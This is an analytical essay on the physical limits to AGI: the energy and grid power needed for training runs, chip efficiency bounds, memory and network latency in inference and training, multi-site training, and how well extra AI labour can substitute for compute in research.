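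Lerchner also argues that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. His own paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), uses this to argue that AI can simulate consciousness but not have it. Even if he is right about consciousness, a system without experiences might still find a new quantity that improves its predictions, and scientists could then name that quantity. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess without learning from human games, so it can't have learned from people how to judge a position. But people had given it the board, the pieces and the rules, whereas physicists have to discover the rules of nature.

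Mathematical results from 2026 partly test whether AI systems trained on human text can discover anything new. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced, including a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The list also includes a proposed proof, in a form that Lean can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Some items are only candidates, but it is no longer plausible that systems trained on human text can only repeat what people have already worked out.

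These results don't refute the abstraction barrier, because people had posed the problems and defined the concepts in them. Mathematics also needs no measurements, so it can't show whether a system can find concepts in raw data. Better evidence would be an AI system producing a new concept that scientists adopt because it helps them predict experiments. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 1900 and give it the measurements that later led to relativity and quantum mechanics. But far less text survives from before 1900 than today's models need, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training text.

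## Energy: power supply and the efficiency of computation

A developer with enough chips and text still needs electricity to run the chips. The grid and nearby power plants limit how many watts a site can draw. The design of the chips limits how much computation each joule buys, a joule being one watt for one second. For a training run, the two limits multiply:

training compute = power × duration × FLOP per joule.

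A developer who can't get a bigger power connection can still train a bigger model by running its chips for longer or installing more efficient ones.

### The energy of one large run

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, estimates that Grok-3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Take a slightly larger run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reach 40 percent utilisation and draw 1,400 watts each with overheads:

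1. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds.
2. At 1,400 watts, this comes to 1.75 × 10¹⁵ joules.
3. A terawatt-hour, or a billion kilowatt-hours, is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the run uses about 0.49 terawatt-hours.
4. To finish in 120 days, the developer needs about 120,000 chips and 169 megawatts.

These figures fit Nvidia's H100. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists it at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 700 watts. Networking, cooling and other equipment roughly double the power. EPRI puts the total at 1,275 watts per chip for a server and about 1,500 for a large cluster. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts for peak demand, which a site must be able to supply even if it usually draws less. Large runs typically reach 30 to 40 percent utilisation, so assuming 40 percent is slightly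 optimistic.

Nvidia's B200, which first shipped in late 2024, draws 1,000 watts but does more than twice as many operations per second as the H100. EPRI calculates that it is 62 percent more efficient. If its overheads grow in proportion, the same run needs far less power.

| Chip and assumptions | Energy | Power over 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 1,400 watts, 40% utilisation | 0.49 TWh | 169 MW |
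| H100, 1,700 watts, 40% utilisation | 0.59 TWh | 205 MW |
| H100, 1,400 watts, 30% utilisation | 0.65 TWh | 225 MW |
| B200, 40% utilisation | 0.30 TWh | 104 MW |
| B200 with 8-bit numbers, at best | 0.15 TWh | 52 MW |

The last row assumes that halving the length of the numbers doubles the efficiency, which EPRI doubts developers will fully achieve.

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of a run. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the first run in the table uses $49 million of electricity. Its chips cost $3.6 billion at $30,000 each, which comes to about $240 million for the 120-day run if they last five years. A developer would rather pay double for electricity than leave the chips idle. Getting 169 megawatts to one place is a harder problem than paying for it.

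Power also limits how many copies of a finished model a site can run. If each chip runs two copies, as in the earlier inference example, and draws 1,400 watts, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would power about 1.4 million copies. That is enough to work on about 14,000 hard problems at a time if each needs 100 parallel attempts.

### What a site could get in 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers in November. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263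 megawatts in 2028.

A gigawatt of H100s could finish the example run in about 20 days if the site did nothing else. So the best-supplied developers already had enough power for a run of this size, and the open question is how much larger a run they can power.

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and the example run would use one-thousandth of the year's total. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, with consumption at AI-focused data centres tripling. It considers much faster growth before 2030 less likely because of equipment shortages and slow grid connections.

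National totals also don't show local strain. Data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI estimates the share could reach 41 to 59 percent by 2030.

Before a large site can connect, the grid operator has to check whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load, and may have to build new ones. In Texas, this process stopped almost completely in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to connect no new data centres until they had audited each project's power and water use, financing and ownership (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres. The state's record demand is 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

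Most of these projects will probably never be built. The requests from data centres in Texas alone come to nearly eight times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. A place in the queue is also cheap compared with the chips. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the first study under the state's new rules. That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, while the H100s to fill it would cost about $21 billion. The operator can't easily tell which projects are serious, so speculative requests delay real ones.

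ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, postponed that first study and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Loudoun County in Virginia also voted to pause new data centre applications, according to a September headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

Some developers try to avoid the queue by generating their own power. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says that the Texas pause may not apply to sites that rely entirely on their own generators. But gas turbines are now also in short supply, after orders rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts for a one-gigawatt site. It expects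 data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that building it is necessarily faster than waiting for a grid connection.

AI data centres are hard to supply because their power demand changes abruptly. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then all wait for data. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Turbines can't easily follow such swings, so operators install batteries to smooth them.

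### Four to sixteen gigawatts

EPRI projects that the largest training runs will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts in 2030. Its formula is

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

In the past, compute grew about 4-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and the duration of runs 1.26-fold, so power grew about 2.3-fold a year. EPRI assumes that compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year and that efficiency will grow 1.33- to 1.52-fold, where the higher figure includes a switch to 8-bit numbers. It assumes that duration will grow only 1.1- to 1.2-fold, because many runs already last about 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and methods.

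Allowing for uncertainty in each factor, EPRI estimates that power will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. Its trend line stood at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025. Five years of growth would raise that to about 4 gigawatts at the lower rate and 16 gigawatts at the higher rate.

The projection depends heavily on compute continuing to grow 4.2-fold a year, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If compute grew threefold a year and the other two factors took middle values, the largest training run in 2030 would draw only about 1.7 gigawatts. The three factors also affect one another. For example, a developer with more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of saving power.

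Epoch AI cautions that its projection does not model whether anyone can supply this much power, and the upper end of 16 gigawatts looks very hard to reach. The IEA projects that all the world's data centres will use an average of 108 gigawatts in 2030, and a single 16-gigawatt run would use 15 percent of that. Even 4 gigawatts exceeds the planned capacity of every site on Epoch AI's list, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites.

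### Whether power or chips are scarcer

In 2024, Epoch AI judged that power would probably limit training before chip manufacturing did. Large power stations take about five years to build, and much of the output of existing ones is already committed to other customers. Fortune (2025) contrasts the strained American grid with China's. It quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who toured Chinese AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem".

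Chips may limit AI more than power does, partly because power equipment costs less. Epoch AI expects the equipment to power a training run in 2030 to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, and thinks that gas or solar plants could expand the power supply substantially within three to five years of a decision to build them. A company that can afford the chips can presumably afford the power too, if it plans early enough. But money can't quickly increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to remain short until at least the end of 2027. American export controls also limit China's supply of the best AI chips, however much electricity it has.

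IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) places shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines on the same timeline as shortages of memory and advanced packaging. If power were the tighter limit, chips would sit unused, and if chips were, data halls with power would sit empty, but companies rarely disclose either. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so power hasn't yet stopped the leading companies from expanding. The evidence doesn't clearly identify a single main limit. Memory seems to limit how many AI chips can be produced through 2027, while power seems to largely determine where and how soon their owners can use them.

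### The environmental objection

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that the race to AGI could hasten catastrophic and irreversible climate change. Low-carbon power is slow to arrive, so they expect fossil fuels to meet most of the additional demand. They also see little reason to think anyone will build an AGI in time to help with the climate.

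The IEA projects that data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI, will use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030. Electricity is only part of all energy use, so this figure does not support the claim that AI will account for 3 percent of global energy consumption. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the global electricity sector's emissions. Powering the whole example run with gas plants would emit roughly 200,000 tonnes.

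These amounts are too small to determine the climate's future, but emissions need to fall quickly, and a gas plant built for a data centre in 2027 may run for decades. The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save the equivalent of 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That would be far more than data centres use. But these uses don't depend on AGI, so the savings are a weak argument for ever larger training runs.

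### How much computation a joule buys

Chips have become steadily more efficient. EPRI cites a gain of 40 percent a year for nine widely used AI chips since 2019, and 26 percent a year for 47 processors from 2010 to 2023. At these rates, efficiency doubles every two to three years. The energy for a typical AI task has fallen much faster, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA, because software has improved too. But reasoning tasks and longer jobs can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so total consumption keeps rising.

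Much of the energy goes into moving numbers. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading a single bit from ordinary memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as more than 500 operations. Chip designers save energy by having the chip use each number many times after fetching it.

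Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy an operation could take with present chip technology by adding up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter. But at very low voltages, transistors leak too much current and become unreliable. With plausible limits for each quantity, the central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, which does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at full speed.

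This estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction. If their efficiency improves by 26 to 40 percent a year, chips would take 16 to 23 years to become 200 times as efficient, though progress could slow well before then. This floor is therefore unlikely to limit early AGI if it arrives within the next decade, and the yearly rate of improvement matters more.

### Landauer's limit

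A much lower floor comes from physics. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A bit can be 0 or 1 before the computer erases it, but has only one possible value afterwards. The number of possible states of the memory has halved, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for this by taking in heat.

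At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in their estimate. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit.

Chips like today's can't get close to Landauer's limit. Heat would randomly flip bits that had so little energy, so reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. Ho and colleagues also assume that even an optimal chip switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but it would need very different circuits.

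### The brain's twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 with its overheads draws as much power as 70 brains. The brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours by a person's 18th birthday, and the example training run uses about 150,000 times as much energy.

A comparison per operation is less certain. If the brain runs at the earlier figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The H100 in the example performs 2.9 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule after accounting for overheads and idle time, so the brain is about 175 times as efficient. Because the brain's speed is uncertain, the true ratio could be below 20 or above 1,700.

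The gap is smaller for finished work. By Epoch AI's earlier figures for GPT-5, an H100 running for an hour does about five hours of human work on tasks the model can do. That is 280 watt-hours per hour of human work, or 14 times what a brain uses in an hour. Training adds little to this if people use the model enough. If the model in the example did the work of 7 million people for eight hours a day, its training would add about 24 watt-hours per hour of human work over a year.

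The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics requires a power station for general intelligence, but engineers don't know how to build a machine that efficient. The brain stores and processes information in the same places, which avoids much of the energy use of moving data. Its cells also signal at most a few hundred times a second, while an H100 GPU runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second. Nobody knows which of these features account for the brain's efficiency, or how to train a system with those features to do what current models do.

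Early AGI may need more power than a brain, just as the first aeroplanes needed petrol engines even though birds fly on little energy. Developers will most likely build it with the chips they can buy at the time. If chip efficiency improves by 26 to 40 percent a year, better chips alone would take 15 to 22 years to close a 175-fold gap with the brain. Better algorithms could close it sooner by reducing the number of operations each job needs, but the first systems would be as efficient as a brain only if that happened before they were built.

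## Communication: memory, networks and the speed of thought

Moving data takes time as well as energy. AI chips calculate so fast that fetching the numbers often takes longer than calculating with them. The numbers may travel a few millimetres from a chip's memory to its processor, across a building to another chip, or hundreds of kilometres to another site. When copies of a finished model share a job, they also have to exchange messages and wait for each other's results.

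### From memory to chip

The chips normally have to read all the active parameters from memory again for every token, because the processor itself has room for only a small part of them. Take the model with 500 billion active parameters from the earlier inference example. At one byte per parameter, these come to 500 gigabytes. If an operator spreads them over 72 chips that each read 8 terabytes per second, reading them once takes

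500 gigabytes / (72 × 8 terabytes per second) = 0.87 milliseconds.

A copy that reads its parameters once per token therefore can't write more than about 1,150 tokens per second, however fast the chips calculate.

The chips also have to exchange results. A large model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. When several chips share a layer, they have to combine their partial results before any of them can start the next. If this exchange takes 10 microseconds per layer, a model with 100 layers needs an extra 1 millisecond per token, and the ceiling falls to about 535 tokens per second.

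At the earlier figure of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, a person thinks at about 8 tokens per second, so this copy, at 535 tokens per second, would think 64 times as fast. But it may need more tokens for the same job. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human software work, which would take this copy between 3 and 31 minutes. That is only about 2 to 19 times as fast as the person.

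### Serving many users at once

An operator who served one user at a time would waste most of a chip. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single chip as the larger of two times:

- reading time = bytes of parameters / memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × users / FLOP per second.

The number of users doesn't affect the reading time, because once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for everybody's next token. For example, an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes and does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. With a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, the formula gives:

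| Users | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 0.02 ms | 206 | 206 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 1.6 ms | 206 | 20,600 |
| 300 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 206 | 62,000 |
| 600 | 4.8 ms | 9.6 ms | 104 | 62,500 |

The chip can serve up to about 300 users for little more than the cost of serving one, but it takes about as long to answer one user as to answer 300. Developers can therefore run many copies cheaply and still be unable to make any one of them fast.

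Long documents weaken this advantage. The chips store intermediate results for all the text in a conversation and read them again for every new token, and users with different conversations can't share them. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that these results take up about 360 kilobytes per token. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the chips read 36 gigabytes of them for each token the model writes. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such users, the chips spend more time reading stored results than reading parameters. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these results to about a sixth of that size, but this requires more arithmetic.

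### Why adding chips stops helping

With more chips, each one has fewer parameters to read, but results have to pass between more of them. Erdil first models this with a delay of one microsecond per hop between chips and four exchanges per layer. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers, running on H100s, his formula gives:

| Chips | Reading time | Time for exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
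| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Twenty-six chips are best here even if cost doesn't matter. If the operator always uses the best number of chips, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20 percent, and halving the network delay cuts it by about 37 percent. Erdil concludes that network delay limits fast inference on short texts more than memory bandwidth does.

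Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements for three PaLM models fit this well. The models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. But Erdil acknowledges that the agreement is partly luck, because several effects he left out happen to cancel.

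Operators can partly get around the need to write one token at a time by using speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B for about the same cost per token. In his full model, which allows for more kinds of delay, Llama 3.1 405B reaches at most 122 tokens per second on H100s, with speculative decoding and 8-bit numbers.

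### What the chips of 2026 change

The 72 chips in the first example have about the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB300 rack. That rack's successor uses the Rubin chip. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists this chip with 2.74 times the bandwidth of the older one, or about 22 terabytes per second, but Nvidia's specification now gives 19.2. At that rate, reading the example model's parameters takes 0.36 milliseconds instead of 0.87. But if the delay between chips stays at 1 millisecond, the ceiling rises only from 535 to about 735 tokens per second. Halving the delay on the older chips would raise it nearly as much.

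Another approach is to keep the parameters on the processor itself. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip does this with a kind of memory that is very fast but takes up a lot of space. According to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*, the chip has 500 megabytes of this memory and reads it at 150 terabytes per second, while a Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory. A rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes, so the 500-gigabyte model would need four racks.

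In August 2026, Nvidia announced that this system had generated 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, given 100,000 tokens of input, and said this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia's result came from a private, pre-release system, while the competitors' results came from publicly available services. Gemma 4 31B is also a small model. If Erdil's square-root rule held for these chips, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach about 850 tokens per second.

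A speed of 100 tokens per second feels fast enough to a human reader, but Nvidia is aiming for up to 1,500 for AI agents that communicate with one another, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*. An agent may have to wait for dozens of other agents' answers in a row, so small delays add up.

### How long a training run has to last

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a model can process millions of tokens at once. But the update steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters the last one produced. To finish sooner, a developer has to take fewer steps and use more text for each. The text used for one step is called a batch.

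Larger batches eventually stop helping. The nudges computed from a batch are an estimate of the best direction in which to change the model, much as an opinion poll is an estimate of what a country thinks. Polling 1,000 people instead of 10 helps a lot, but polling a million instead of 100,000 barely changes the result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from Sam McCandlish and others:

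improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size).

The noise scale measures how much the estimates vary from one piece of text to another. Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the noise scale to the noise scale makes each step 5.5 times as useful. Another tenfold increase makes each step only 1.8 times as useful, so a developer would use ten times the compute per step to save less than half the steps. The returns start to fall quickly at a point researchers call the critical batch size.

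A training run therefore needs some minimum number of steps. Each step also takes a minimum time, because the calculation has to pass through the layers in order and then back again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the largest run that could finish in three months:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications in a row for each step, two per block on the way forward and two on the way back.
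2. Starting a multiplication and exchanging its results takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
4. With 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.7 quadrillion tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, it has about 440 trillion parameters, and the formula C = 6 × N × D gives 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A larger run could not finish in time with any number of chips. This limit is known as the latency wall, and Epoch AI similarly put it between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP in 2024. The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Halving the delay would leave time for twice as many steps and so twice as much text, which would suit a model twice as large. The limit would then be four times as high.

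Today's pre-training runs take far longer than this minimum. The example run from earlier sections has a million steps. With 100 blocks, its minimum duration would be one hour, but it takes 17 days on 10,000 chips.

Reinforcement learning may be much closer to a limit of this kind, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Faster inference therefore also speeds up training. An attempt of a million tokens takes 31 minutes at 535 tokens per second, so only about 4,200 consecutive rounds fit into 90 days. At 100 tokens per second, fewer than 800 would fit. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but some attempts will then come from an outdated version of the model.

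### When chips begin to wait

Well before the latency wall, many of a developer's chips would sit idle part of the time, waiting for data. When more chips share a matrix multiplication, each chip's arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it has to fetch and send, just as cutting a cube into eight smaller cubes gives each one an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface. At some point, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

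Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches through ways to divide a three-month training run among chips. They estimate that when an ordinary model is trained on H100s, each chip's useful output falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the energy example. For sparse models, they estimate a threshold of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older A100 has a slightly higher threshold for ordinary models, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia has increased the speed of its chips more than the speed of the links between them.

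The program can also test imaginary hardware:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run, ordinary model |
|---|---|
| H100 with the usual links | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Each improvement alone helps fairly little, because the other problem soon takes over.

Rubin partly provides the faster links. By Nvidia's specifications, it does 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the H100, and its links to other racks are about four and a half times as fast, so the ratio of computing speed to link speed has hardly changed. The larger change is that 72 chips now share the fastest links, up from eight. This should raise the limit above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it doesn't remove the delays that set the latency wall.

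Better algorithms could matter more than better links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 1,000 times the compute could use batches about three times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek found growth closer to the cube root, which would make the batches ten times as large. If growth is that fast, chips would stay busy in runs of up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would help too, but there is little research on how much ability they would lose.

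At 2024 rental prices, even a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. The latency wall is therefore unlikely to limit pre-training for early AGI unless computation becomes much cheaper first.

### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get enough power at one site may have to spread a training run across several. Each site trains on its own share of the text, and the sites combine their updates after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 1 terabit per second. If computing each step takes 1.5 seconds, as in the example run, the chips would work less than a tenth of the time.

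Distance itself is a smaller problem. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking data centres across the United States. Combining updates over this loop would have a delay of 110 milliseconds, so about 240 million steps would fit in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Bandwidth is a tighter limit, but developers can buy more of it. Epoch AI estimated that a 300-day training run could reach about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with a single 51-terabit network switch at each site. It expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second to be feasible by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 4 petabits per second, the 2-terabyte update would take 4 milliseconds.

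Sites can also exchange updates less often. If they do so every 100 steps, the 16 seconds come to 0.16 seconds per step, and the chips work 90 percent of the time. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a method for this:

1. Every site starts from the same model and trains its own copy for many steps, on different text.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start and sends that difference to the others.
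3. Software averages the differences and moves the shared model in that direction, going further when successive averages agree.
4. All sites start again from the new shared model.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models isn't necessarily a good model. In the original experiments, though, eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps performed as well as groups that exchanged them at every step. Those models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. Zachary Charles and others at Google later tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the loss rose with the number of separately trained copies, but that DiLoCo performed better relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

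A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in portions while training continues and shortens each number in the update to four bits. This shrinks the 2-terabyte update to half a terabyte, which takes 4 seconds to send, or 0.04 seconds per step if sites send it every 100 steps. If the chips can keep training during the transfer, it adds no delay.

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a variant of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. Training on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of Chinchilla's training compute. The run showed that training over long distances works outside a single company's network, but at roughly one ten-thousandth of the scale of a leading run.

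Large companies have invested in fast links instead. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training jobs. Nvidia now sells network equipment for this purpose and claims it makes exchanges between sites 1.9 times as fast. These announcements don't show how much chip time a leading run loses when it spans two sites.

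Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites, which can generate attempts and send them to a central site for training. An attempt of a million tokens is about 4 megabytes of text, 1/500,000 the size of the 2-terabyte update, so the distant sites mainly need bandwidth to receive occasional new versions of the model.

### A thousand copies on one job

With enough chips, an operator can also put many copies of a finished model on one job. How much time this saves depends on how much of the job has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the speed-up as

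1 / (s + (1 − s) / n),

where s is the share of the work that only one copy can do at a time and n is the number of copies. If s is 5 percent, 1,000 copies finish the job about 20 times as fast as one.

| Share in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 5% | 7 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 4 times | 5 times | 5 times |

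A single copy that ran 50 times as fast would beat the 1,000 copies on any job with 5 percent sequential work, because the extra speed also shortens the sequential part, which the copies can't divide among themselves. Limits on token speed are therefore more important than they may seem for an operator who already has plenty of copies.

Amdahl's law also overstates the speed-up because it leaves out the overhead of dividing the work. Suppose that the serial share s is 5 percent and each copy adds 0.01 percent of the original job time for coordination. The speed-up then peaks at about 14 with 100 copies and falls to less than 7 with 1,000. If each of 1,000 copies also wrote a 1,000-token report for all the others, each would have to read almost a million tokens. An operator can reduce this reading by grouping the copies under coordinators, as companies do with staff, but messages then take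 longer to arrive and may lose details.

Experiments with teams of AI agents are consistent with this. In 2025, Yubin Kim and others, mostly at Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. On financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each action depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. The teams had a fixed amount of computation, so any they used for messages was unavailable for the task.

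Anthropic reported in the same year that a team of Claude models did 90 percent better than a single one on its internal test of research questions. But its teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with 4 times for single agents, so some of the gain may have come from the additional computation instead of the teamwork. Both results are from older models. Newer ones may waste less effort on coordination, but they would still have to do the sequential steps in order.

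Genewein and colleagues consider large groups of cooperating AI systems one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. They also mention that AI converted Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such a job is presumably easy to divide, because the old program already determines what each part has to do, and 500 copies of an AI could convert 1,000 lines each. Designing a new program of that length would be harder to divide, since many decisions about one part would have to wait until another part worked.

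## Whether one input can make up for another

If machine labour becomes cheap and plentiful, a developer could use it to find better algorithms that get more out of its existing chips, training text and power. Each physical limit would then matter less, to a degree that depends on how well extra labour can replace whatever is scarce.

AI research is the most important case, because AI systems that do this work could improve themselves. The research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas and write programs, and chips to test the ideas. Better researchers can save some compute by choosing their experiments more carefully or running them on smaller models, but they still need some to find out whether an idea works.

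### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any mix of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common one for AI research:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K the compute for experiments, L the labour, and γ the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is zero, adding researchers beyond the number the compute can support produces no extra research, just as a haulage firm moves no extra freight by hiring more drivers than it has lorries. When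 σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and a developer gets much more labour but no more compute. Its research output then grows by these factors:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

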